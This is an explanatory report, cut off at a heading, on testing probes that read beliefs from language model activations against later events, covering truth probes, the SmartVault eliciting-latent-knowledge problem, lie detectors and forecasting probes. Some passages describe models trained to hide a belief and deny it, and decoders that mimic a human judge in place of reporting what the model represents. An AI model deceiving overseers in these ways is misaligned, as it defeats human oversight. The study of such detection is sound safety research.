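# Checking a Model's Decoded Beliefs Against Later Events and Expert Investigation

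## What decoded beliefs are and why they need checking against the world

A decoded belief is a claim about the world that researchers read from an AI model's internal activity rather than from the text it writes. The text depends on how the question is worded and on the kinds of answer the model's training rewarded, and it may omit or contradict information that the model carries internally. A reliable way to recover that information would be useful wherever people rely on a model to assess something they can't easily see for themselves, such as a company's finances or a machine's safety. But nobody has a full list of right answers to such questions, so to find out whether decoded beliefs can be trusted, someone has to check a sample of them against later events or pay experts to investigate.

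### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of computations called layers then changes these lists, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and the model uses the last list to assign a probability to every possible next token. The lists at the intermediate stages are called the model's activations. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) compare reading activations to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. Researchers have much better access to a model than a scanner gives to a brain, because they can record every number exactly and rerun the same sentence at will, but they lack a way to tell what the numbers mean.

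A probe is a small classifier or regression that translates activations into one quantity of interest. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe. They took 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, and ran each through a model. At each layer they recorded the activations at the final full stop, where information from the whole sentence has had a chance to collect. In their main model that gives a list h of 4,096 numbers. They subtracted the average list μ and fitted a list of weights w, using 70% of the statements, so that

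p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

came out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. They then applied the same weights to the remaining 30%. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, showed that an even simpler choice of w works about as well in larger models: the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

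A probe can score well on the held-out statements and still fail on negated ones. Poulis and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their probes were almost perfect on the held-out statements from the fourth layer on. But when they applied the probes from layers 4 to 10 to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", AUROC fell to about 0. These probes ranked false statements above true ones, which suggests that they had picked up a surface feature of the sentences. Probes from the middle layers did not have this fault.

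Marks and Tegmark tested for a related confusion between true text and merely probable text. A probe fitted only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. In their two larger models, a probe fitted on comparisons of numbers exceeded 95% accuracy on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. This is good evidence that the probe detects something more general than plausibility. But Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed", because they used only uncontroversial statements. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this difficulty is built into the method, because a labelled dataset has to consist of settled claims, and on settled claims truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. Claims about future events would distinguish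 truth from these properties, but they cannot go into the dataset because nobody has the labels yet.

Despite these problems, activations can hold information that is garbled in the written answer. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, and then whether it was incorrect. An ordinary probe fitted on the first wording scored an AUROC of 0.815 on that wording but only 0.650 on the negated one. The models' written verdicts on the negated wording scored 0.665. The researchers then compared activations for the same input under different instructions, found the few directions in which the activations differed, and removed those directions from the probe. The corrected probe scored 0.802 on the negated wording, so the activations still held the judgment even though the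 first probe and the written verdicts both reflected it poorly.

### A board game has a complete answer key

The cleanest tests of probes come from board games. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place and flip black and white discs. The model saw only the sequence of squares played, without a board or the rules. They then trained probes to read the state of each square from the model's activations. A short program can compute the board from the moves, so every probe reading can be checked against the correct answer. Their best nonlinear probe (a small neural network) misread 1.7% of squares, while linear probes misread at least 20%.

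The answer key also let other researchers find out what had gone wrong with the linear probes. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels for the squares from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy. The model had been tracking the board in terms that the first researchers had not thought to use.

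Rules that cover every legal position also let testers choose to look where errors are likely. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained models to output the full state of a chess game from its moves, without a probe, and scored them on human games and on games of random legal moves. On human games, performance largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On random games of the same length, differences between designs continued to appear up to the largest models tested, exposing failures that a tester using only human games would have missed.

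No such program exists for the open world. No set of rules computes from public text whether a supplier is about to fail or whether a laboratory faked its results. People learn the answer from a later event, a published figure or an investigation, and in many cases nobody ever learns it.

### The SmartVault

The best-known account of what can go wrong without an answer key is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on making AI systems do what people intend. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people.

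Some action sequences would let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or would tamper with the camera. The predicted footage looks fine in either case, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must in some way have inferred that the swap or tampering would happen. The aim is to extract that information. In announcing the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The "mine" and "yours" labels solved this problem for Othello, but here there is no program that computes the right answers.

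Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a decoder that has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on scenes simple enough for them to label with confidence. This training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents as true, or a human simulator, which reports what a human judge would conclude from the footage and the actions.

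For a given scene, y is what really happened, m is what the predictor represents, and h is what the judge concludes. The direct translator outputs m and the human simulator outputs h. The judge supplies the training labels, so each label is also h.

1. In the training scenes the judge is right, so h = y.
2. These scenes are easy, so the predictor is right too, and m = y.
3. It follows that m = h in every training scene. Both reporters give the same answer, and both match the label.
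4. Training works by reducing a total error computed from the answers and the labels. That total is identical for the two reporters, so the data give no reason to prefer either, and a million more scenes of the same kind would change nothing.

The problem is worse when the judge makes mistakes. Where h differs from y, the label repeats the judge's mistake, so the human simulator still matches the label and the direct translator is penalized for answering correctly.

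In a scene with a good fake, the diamond is gone and the predictor represents it as gone, but the judge would say it is there. If someone opens the case and has the stone examined, the label becomes y instead of h, and the direct translator is right where the human simulator is wrong. After a thousand easy scenes and ten such inspections, the direct translator would have made 0 errors and the human simulator 10. A later event, such as the diamond turning up for sale abroad, could also correct the label. Such checks distinguish the two reporters only on scenes the judge would have got wrong. Even on those scenes, a decoder that simulates a later, better-informed investigator would pass.

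Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalised and proved part of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If a training method does not distinguish between systems that perform equally well in training, and the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the method may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, a fully capable system will always simulate the evaluator. The first result shows that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. It also assumes training on behaviour alone, so it does not rule out methods that examine the model's internals.

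Probes use the model's internal states, but much of the problem remains. People choose and label the statements used to fit a probe, and they choose statements that people judge correctly. A probe that had learned to detect whether informed people would accept a statement would score as well on these as one that detects whether the model takes the statement to be true.

### True claims and held claims

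Friedl and colleagues distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the world, from an honest answer, which matches the system's own best guess about the world. A decoded claim can likewise match only the world, only the system's best guess, both, or neither.

| | The model holds the claim | The model does not hold the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is true** | The probe has read the model correctly, and the model is right | The probe has picked up something else that agrees with the facts, such as common opinion |
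| **The claim is false** | The probe has read the model correctly, and the model is mistaken | The probe has misread the model, and the claim is wrong as well |

A resolution is the later event, published figure or finding that settles whether a claim was true. It doesn't show whether the model believed the claim. Suppose that 80 out of 100 decoded beliefs turn out true. The probe may have read the model faithfully, in which case the model held all 100 beliefs and was wrong about 20. The model may also have held none of them, if the probe was tracking expert opinion and the experts were right 80 times. Resolutions can rule out a particular rival explanation, as the inspections ruled out a simulator of the human judge, but they cannot show that the remaining explanation is the model's belief. They also count a faithful reading of a mistaken belief as an error.

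Researchers have tried to determine the column by other means, with mixed success. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for detecting sabotage and deception, acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something. It therefore accepts any of several working criteria, such as the model having done well on training text that it could not have predicted without internalising the statement. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a "default belief" as a stance that the ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and discarded questions on which the model disagreed with the facts. This is reasonable for catching a model contradicting what it knows, but it empties the lower left cell of the table, so a probe for truth and a probe for belief would get the same score on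 the remaining questions. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also raises the possibility that truth probes track coherence or likelihood rather than belief.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that the task is partly circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires some working form of lie detection. They got around this by training 13 models to state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and deny it in their final answers. They tested three detectors: two activation probes and one based on the probabilities the model gives to its answers. When researchers simply instructed the underlying models to lie, the detectors had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, and guessing gives 0.5.) On the specially trained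 models, their balanced accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.65. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

Interventions offer a different kind of evidence. Nanda and colleagues changed the Othello model's activations along the probe's directions so that the probe would read a slightly different board, then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on that board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the intervention. This is strong evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, which checking the probe's readings against the world could not have shown.

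How much the column matters depends on how the probe will be used. An owner who wants to know whether the diamond is in the vault needs a true answer and may not care where it comes from. But the owner will mostly want to use the probe on scenes that nobody inspects, and its accuracy there depends on why it was accurate before. A probe that tracked the beliefs of a well-informed model might also be right about scenes that would fool a person, but one that tracked human opinion would be wrong about them.

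### Scoring a spot check

A spot check compares a sample of decoded beliefs with their resolutions to judge the rest. The sample has to come from checkable cases, which are beliefs whose resolutions someone can obtain in time and at a reasonable cost. Here is an invented sample of five, with the probability a probe gave each claim.

| Claim | Probability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| The central bank cuts its rate in March | 0.9 | True |
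| The firm reports a quarterly profit | 0.8 | True |
| The inspection of the bridge finds no cracks | 0.7 | False |
| The strike ends before May | 0.4 | True |
| The court overturns the fine | 0.2 | False |

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The five squares are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.04. They add up to 0.94, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.188. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25. Someone who thinks a claim has probability q but states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p = q, so the rule rewards honest answers. Economists pay people by this rule to get them to report their real opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein note that this method fails with a language model, because the model cannot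 receive the money and money may not motivate it. This report therefore uses the Brier score only as a measure.

AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the share of true-false pairs in which the true claim has the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Three true claims and two false ones make six pairs, and the true claim has the higher probability in five of them. The exception is the strike at 0.4 against the bridge at 0.7. AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all five probabilities would leave AUROC unchanged but raise the Brier score to 0.287. With so few cases, one outcome can change AUROC considerably. If the bridge had been sound, AUROC would have been 1.

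Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims come true. Of all the claims that a well-calibrated probe puts at 70%, about 70% should come true. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. One sorts the predictions into bins by probability, takes the difference in each bin between the average probability and the share of true claims, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of predictions n in it:

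ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share true − average probability|

With two bins divided at 0.5, the upper bin has an average probability of 0.8 and two thirds of its claims are true, a gap of 0.133. The lower bin has an average probability of 0.3 and half of its claims are true, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is (3/5)(0.133) + (2/5)(0.2) = 0.16. This result depends heavily on the choice of bins. A single bin gives an ECE of 0, because the average probability and the share of true claims both happen to be 0.6, while a separate bin for each prediction gives 0.36. An ECE means little unless the researchers also state the bins and the number of cases.

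None of these figures shows how hard the cases were. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading a probe's score against a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict without the model's activations, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict. The useful quantity is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

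Garg probed small models that pool the results of several studies, scoring the probes by the share of variation they explained. When the type of data changed, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the share of the range between them that the probes covered rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. Garg also revisited four well-known probing studies of language models, including the work on Othello and on truth. Some of their claims held up against a floor computed from the input text, but the text largely explained others. In a spot check, an AUROC of 0.83 is therefore unimpressive if the wording of the claims alone would have given 0.80.

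Checkable claims tend to resolve soon, publicly and with little effort, and people can often judge such claims fairly well without a probe. The high-stakes cases where people would most want a probe tend to concern facts that are hidden, slow to emerge or hard to establish. A probe's good record on checkable claims may therefore be weak evidence of its accuracy on uncheckable ones, and adding more cases of the same kind does not help.

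## Probes on forecasting models, scored against news events

News reports record who won a vote or where a summit took place, so researchers can use them to check thousands of predictions without paying anyone to investigate. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, used such events to compare the probability a model writes down for a forecast with the one a probe reads from its activations. They work at Goodfire, which studies the internals of AI models, and Eternis, which builds forecasting models. Goodfire's AI agents ran the experiments, and the researchers reviewed the designs and results. On the main test, the probe's probabilities were better calibrated than the written ones, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

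### The model and its questions

The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, has about 8 billion parameters. Eternis trained it from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose open model, using reinforcement learning. During training, the model answers questions whose outcomes are on record, a program checks the answers, and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct ones.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a dataset that Chandak, Goel and colleagues built from news articles for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). One language model reads an article and writes up to three questions, each with a short answer taken word for word from the text. A second model discards questions that the article doesn't settle, picks the best of the rest and rewrites any wording that gives the answer away. Before the rewriting, over 40% of the selected questions directly contained the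 answer. The method produced 52,183 training questions from about 248,000 articles. For example, it can produce a question about who will become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, with the answer Yulia Svyrydenko.

For the test set, Chandak and colleagues started with 1,000 questions from five news outlets. They dropped questions that another model could not answer even with a web search, that had actually resolved before May 2025, or that they judged ambiguous, already settled or too local. The remaining 302 questions all resolved between May and August 2025. Most of the prompts include passages from news articles published at least a month before the resolution date.

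Eternis-Forecaster reasons in writing, then gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. Its prompt includes the rule that will determine its reward, a version of the Brier score, so its best policy is to state the true chance. But it was overconfident on a version of the test set with 296 of the questions and shorter prompts. About 37% of its answers were right, while its stated confidence averaged about 50%.

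### Pooling thousands of tokens

The probes described so far read activations at a single token. A forecasting prompt with articles runs to about 2,900 tokens before the model has written anything, and information about the forecast may be scattered across all of them. Sarfati and colleagues therefore combined the activations x₁, …, x_N of a whole sequence before fitting the probe. They tried three ways of doing so:

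- Mean pooling takes the plain average, (1/N) Σ xᵢ.
- Attention pooling takes a weighted average, Σ aᵢxᵢ. The weights aᵢ are proportional to exp(q · xᵢ), where q is a list of numbers fitted in training, so tokens that help the prediction can count for more.
- Covariance pooling records which features rise and fall together. Two fitted matrices, L and R, each reduce a token's activations to 64 numbers. The method multiplies every number in one set by every number in the other and averages the products over all tokens: (1/N) Σ (Lᵀxᵢ)(Rᵀxᵢ)ᵀ.

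Suppose each token has two features, with values (1, 1) and (−1, −1) for the tokens in one run and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in another. Both runs average to (0, 0), so mean pooling cannot tell them apart. Covariance pooling can, because the average product of the two features is 1 in the first run and −1 in the second.

Every method ended with a weighted sum, which the σ function from the previous section turns into a probability. The researchers fitted probes for 756 combinations, covering all 36 layers and seven points between the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning. Attention probes ranked answers well but gave probabilities that were too high. Covariance probes ranked them equally well and were much better calibrated, so the researchers chose a covariance probe at layer 21 that reads the activations late in the reasoning. They appear to have chosen it using results on the test questions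 themselves. If so, the headline figures probably overstate the probe's performance somewhat.

### What the probe predicts

The training target is whether the model's own answer will turn out to be correct. For each training question, the researchers ran the model once, and a language model compared the answer with the recorded outcome. The label y is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training minimises the average of

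−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where p is the probe's output. This penalty is large when the probe gives a high probability to an answer that proves wrong, or a low one to an answer that proves right.

A probability of this kind applies only to the answer the model gives. Suppose the model answers "candidate A" to a question about the next prime minister and the probe gives 0.3. This implies that A has a 30% chance, but not how the other 70% divides among B, C and everyone else. On a yes-or-no question, the remainder would all belong to the other answer, but OpenForesight questions are open-ended, so most of the forecast remains unknown.

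The probe may be estimating how hard the question is rather than assessing candidate A. Probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76, roughly the same as the probe the researchers chose. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in every run on a given question, so a probe reading them must give every run the same probability, whatever answers the model goes on to write. Such a probe can rank forecasts only by telling easy questions from hard ones, and the chosen probe may rank them mostly in the same way. This is still useful to someone deciding which forecasts to rely on, but the resulting probability is closer to an estimate of the model's success rate on a type of question than to a belief about who will become prime minister.

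Other methods get closer to the content of the forecast. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) decoded which answer a model would eventually give, often long before its written reasoning revealed it. Sarfati and colleagues forced a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, to answer without reasoning, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to candidate answers. On 67% of the test questions, the forced answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning freely. These probabilities are the closest thing in the study to a belief about the event, although they come from the model's output and not from a probe.

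Using outcomes as labels avoids one problem in the SmartVault example, where the labels repeated the human judge's mistakes. If informed people expected A to win but B won, the label records B's win. But a probe trained on outcome labels may still not report what the model believes, because it can fit those labels using any pattern in the activations that correlates with correct answers.

The researchers have some evidence that the probe tracks the model's own confidence. They removed news articles from prompts one at a time, or inserted a misleading one, and measured how the stated probability changed. In 84% of 1,792 cases, an attention probe at layer 20 moved in the same direction as the stated probability. In 107 cases, removing an article shifted the stated probability by more than 0.05 without any detectable change in the written reasoning, and the probe still moved in the same direction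 as the stated probability in 78.5% of them. The probe is therefore unlikely to respond only to fixed features of the question, such as its topic. It could still be responding to how much relevant evidence the prompt contains, which would also affect the model's confidence.

### Better calibrated, but no better at ranking

For the main test, the researchers ran Eternis-Forecaster ten times on each of the 302 questions. They repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, training only the probes and not the models. The GLM tests used 296 questions with improved background articles.

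| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated confidence | ECE, probe | ECE, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |

Eternis-Forecaster's stated confidence was nearly right below 0.5 but much too high above it. Answers stated at 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. The probe's estimates stayed close to the observed frequencies over the whole range, and their ECE was about half that of the stated confidence. The two had almost identical AUROCs, so they separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

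The stated probabilities are in a reasonable order but on the wrong scale, so they could be corrected from past outcomes without looking at activations. This would involve plotting how often past answers came true at each level of stated confidence, fitting a rising curve and reading new probabilities off it. Such a curve would turn 0.93 into about 0.70 and 0.75 into about 0.44. Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls, while Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable parameters. The forecasting comparison was not quite fair, because the probe learned from tens of thousands of outcomes while the stated confidence was left uncorrected.

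*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer design, in which the same training questions are used to fit a probe and to recalibrate stated confidence by isotonic regression. Sarfati and colleagues included recalibrated stated confidence only in a separate experiment on competition mathematics. In that experiment, on a version of Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence well, the recalibrated statements had an ECE of 0.125 and the probe 0.143. The probe was better at ranking, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. Forecasters already use Platt scaling, which improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses.

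A recalibrated stated confidence might therefore match the probe on OpenForesight, or come close. The probe's lower ECE would then not be evidence that the activations hold information about the future that the model does not state. Sarfati and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge, but the same results could arise because the probe had more labelled examples to calibrate on. A speaker discussing *Cognitive Dissonance*, an earlier study of disagreements between probes and model outputs, favours this kind of explanation. The speaker attributes probes' advantage over model answers mostly to calibration, because the probe is trained on many labelled examples while the model answers without any.

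The GLM models look like a stronger case because their probes also ranked answers better, but part of that advantage may come from leaked text. The researchers cut off the probe's input before the final answer, yet GLM-4.7-Flash had often drafted an answer earlier in its reasoning, and GLM-4.5-Air had sometimes written down a probability. A probe could pick up on either, so the researchers repeated the comparison on runs without such leaks. For GLM-4.5-Air, 1,747 of 2,960 runs remained, and the probe's AUROC was still higher by 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 runs remained, and the advantage fell to 0.055 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111), so the probe may have had no advantage in ranking. Those 423 runs are also an odd sample, because when the model finishes reasoning without drafting an answer, either the question or its approach to it is probably unusual.

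### The result depends on which questions are checked

Sarfati and colleagues applied the Eternis-Forecaster probe to two further sets of questions without refitting it. The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence on both, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on questions from Sky Sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera. On the Al Jazeera questions, its probabilities were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with about 4 on the main test, so the main test alone would have greatly understated its error there.

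The cause is unclear. Al Jazeera was one of the five outlets used for the main test, so an unfamiliar source cannot be the whole explanation. The additional Al Jazeera questions date from late 2025 and early 2026, and Chandak and colleagues had already found that accuracy declined month by month between May and August 2025. The sets also differ in the evidence they provide. For example, the Sky Sports prompts contain no retrieved articles.

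Eternis-Forecaster is far more accurate when the articles in its prompt mention the correct answer. Sarfati and colleagues had a language model check each prompt for this. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the answer was mentioned, depending on the set of questions, and only 26% to 33% of the time when it wasn't. The researchers consider this a good trait in a forecaster, because the model finds the right candidate when the prompt contains it. It also makes overall accuracy depend heavily on how many prompts contain the answer. For example, a model that is 90% accurate with the answer present and 30% accurate without it would score 36% overall if 10% of prompts contained the answer, and 60% if half did.

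The mix of prompts also affects a probe's scores. Suppose 10 of 100 prompts contain the answer, and the model gets 9 of those 10 right and 27 of the other 90. A signal that only detects whether the prompt contains the answer, and gives 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't, would have an AUROC of 0.62 and, in the long run, an ECE of 0. So a signal can be perfectly calibrated and rank answers better than chance without containing a view about any event. A floor of the kind Garg recommends, computed from simple features of the prompt, would show how much of the 0.756 such a signal accounts for.

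The hidden facts that people would most want a probe to uncover resemble the questions in prompts without the answer, which the model usually gets wrong. The probe's calibration on those prompts alone would better indicate how reliable it is on such facts than its average calibration over the whole test set.

### Ten runs on one question are not ten questions

The main test has 3,020 runs but only 302 events. When a surprising candidate wins an election, all ten runs on that election may be wrong together, and the nine extra runs then add almost nothing to what the first one showed about the model's accuracy. With an accuracy p of 0.37 and a correlation r between the correctness of two runs on the same question, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

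√[ p(1 − p)/3,020 × (1 + 9r) ].

The standard error is 0.9 percentage points if the runs are independent (r = 0), 2.1 points if r is 0.5, and 2.8 points if the runs always agree (r = 1), which is the same as for 302 single runs. The 95% interval around 37% is therefore about 35% to 39% if the runs are independent and 32% to 42% if they always agree.

The truth lies between these limits. At a setting with little randomness, 66% of the runs on a typical question gave that question's most common answer, and at the most random setting 30% did. The researchers' appendix gives a standard error of 0.9 points for 2,960 runs, which treats the runs as independent. That is adequate for comparing settings on the same questions, as the appendix does, but too small for estimating how the model would do on new questions. For most of their other intervals, including those for the GLM models, the researchers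 used a sounder method, in which they repeatedly drew whole questions at random, with all their runs, and recalculated the result each time.

The central comparison, 0.044 against 0.093, has no reported interval. Expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead in small samples because chance alone produces gaps between probabilities and outcomes, and ECE counts gaps in either direction as error. For a perfectly calibrated probe whose predictions fall evenly into ten bins, with 302 questions and ten runs on each, a rough calculation puts the expected ECE at about 0.02 if the runs are independent and about 0.06 if they always agree. The measured 0.044 lies between these values, so the probe might be perfectly calibrated on this population, or it might be slightly off.

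The model's stated confidence, however, is too high for chance to explain. In the runs on 296 questions, about 22% of answers had a stated confidence above 0.9, but only about 72% of those were right, a gap of at least 18 points. Even if all ten runs on a question always agreed, these answers would count as about 65 independent questions, with a standard error under 6 points. It is still uncertain how much better the probe is. More questions would settle that, but more runs on the same questions would help only a little. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has released 1,417 resolved questions from October to December 2025, with enough background research to answer them offline. At the same accuracy, a set of that size would reduce the worst-case standard error from 2.8 to 1.3 points.

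### Questions that had already resolved

The study appeared in July 2026, nearly a year after the last of the 302 questions resolved, so it is a backtest, which scores predictions about events whose outcomes are already known. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because Qwen3-8B came out in April 2025, before any of these events, and its later forecasting training used only questions that resolved up to that month.

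Information from after the event can still get in by other routes. News outlets report some events late, so an article that seems to predate the resolution may already contain it. Chandak and colleagues used a model with web search to find the earliest date on which each answer was known. For about 30% of the questions, that date was more than a month away from the one originally attached to the question, which is enough for the answer to get past a one-month gap between articles and resolution. They corrected for this in the test set, but the correction relies on the search finding the true date. The wording of a question can also reveal part of the answer. A question about who will give Harvard one week to produce its records implies that somebody will, because its writer had read that somebody did. A model answering it doesn't have to judge whether the event will happen. A later section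 covers other biases in archives of resolved questions.

Researchers who know the outcomes can also inflate a probe's score by trying hundreds of combinations of layer, pooling method and reading point, then reporting the one that did best. Holding back a set of questions until the end prevents this. For the GLM models, Sarfati and colleagues chose their probes on separate validation questions.

A time-stamped forward test would prevent all of these problems. The researchers would fix the model, the probe's weights and the articles, then publish a probability for every question before its event. The articles could not contain the outcomes, and the choice of layer could not depend on them. The researchers would also have to account for every question on the list, including ambiguous or unresolved ones, which a backtest can leave out without any record.

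Several groups already run tests of this kind on written forecasts. Lightning Rod Labs reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.0% for its forecasting model *Foresight-32B* on 251 questions that were still open on the prediction market Polymarket in July and August 2025. *WorldCup Arena* asks models about upcoming football matches. *Futurex Online* posts questions before their end times, such as what exact revenue the company Keysight would report on 19 August 2026. Adding a probe to such a test would take little work, because someone with access to the model's activations would only need to run the probe when the model answers and store the result.

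### Checking a probe against the model instead of the world

Sarfati and colleagues compared their probe with events but left open how faithfully it reads the model. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) did roughly the reverse in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave a language model, Llama-2-7B, a series of numbers to continue. Running the model many times produces a distribution of answers, which shows the model's prediction and how uncertain it is. The researchers wanted to read this distribution from the activations in a single pass, before the model generated any digits.

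For each series they drew 100 continuations from the model. They then trained a probe on the activations of the last eight layers to predict seven quantiles of the distribution, which are the values below which a given share of the answers fall. For a quantile level τ, a predicted value q and a sampled answer y, the penalty is

max[ τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y) ].

With τ at 0.95, the penalty for a value that is too low is 19 times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The average penalty is therefore smallest when 95% of the samples lie below q.

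The researchers tested the probe by counting how many of the model's samples fell inside the probe's predicted intervals. On artificial series, intervals meant to contain 90% of the samples contained 90.5% to 91.3%. This is a much more direct test of whether a probe reads the model than any comparison with events, and it provides far more data per question than a single right-or-wrong outcome. It also showed that the probe's accuracy depended on its training data. On real series, such as numbers of births or air passengers, the 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when the probe had trained on other series from the same collections, 82.1% when it had trained on different collections, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial data.

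Only one small part of the study compares predictions with the true next value, and it uses artificial series. The probe, which reads the model's activations, had a mean squared error of 0.0562, almost as low as the 0.0555 from averaging the model's own samples. Both figures reflect how well the model continues artificial curves more than how well it understands real events.

Researchers can draw samples from a forecasting model on any question, including one that will never resolve, and compare a probe's reading with those samples. This lets them test how faithfully the probe reads the model even in high-stakes cases where they cannot test whether the model is right. But the comparison does not measure the model's accuracy. If all the samples for next month's inflation-adjusted sales lie between 90 and 110 and the published figure is 150, a probe that reports a range of 90 to 110 still gets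 a perfect score.

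## Economic statistics read from hidden states, and whether they are beliefs

Statistical agencies publish figures such as how many people in each county are out of work or how many borrowers have fallen behind on their mortgages, and researchers can check a model's estimates against them for free. Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, used such figures to test whether a model's activations, which they call hidden states, yield better estimates than its written answers. One of their aims was to fill gaps in economic data. The activations gave better estimates on most statistics. It is much harder to tell whether the model believed those estimates, because a probe fitted to true figures may be computing them from other things the model represents about a place.

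### An estimate for every US county

The main dataset covers 3,142 US counties and nine statistics for 2019, including population, the unemployment rate and the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. For each county and statistic, Buckmann and colleagues gave a model an unfinished sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They extracted the written answer from the model's continuation and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt for the probe. Most of their results come from Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and they used layer 25 because it scored best. The differences between layers were small, so choosing the best one can't have raised the probe's score much.

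Each prompt gives a list h of 4,096 numbers. The probe's estimate is w · h + b, and ridge regression finds the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (y − w · h − b)² + λ Σ wⱼ²,

where y is the published figure, or its logarithm for lopsided statistics such as population. The second term penalises large weights. The probe needs it because there are more weights than counties. Without the penalty, some set of weights would match every training county exactly, even if the figures were random.

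Counties in the same state tend to be similar, so a probe trained on half of Mississippi's counties could do well on the other half just by identifying the state. To prevent this, the researchers never split a state between training and test data. They fitted the probe on about four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining states, and rotated until every state had been tested. A probe could still benefit from similarities between neighbouring states, such as Mississippi and Alabama.

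They scored the estimates by Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true figures. If d is the difference between a county's two ranks and there are n counties without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's ρ is 1 when the estimates put the counties in the true order and about 0 when their order is random. If the estimates rank five counties 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 and the true order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the squared rank differences sum to 4 and ρ is 0.8.

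### Rare statistics and common ones

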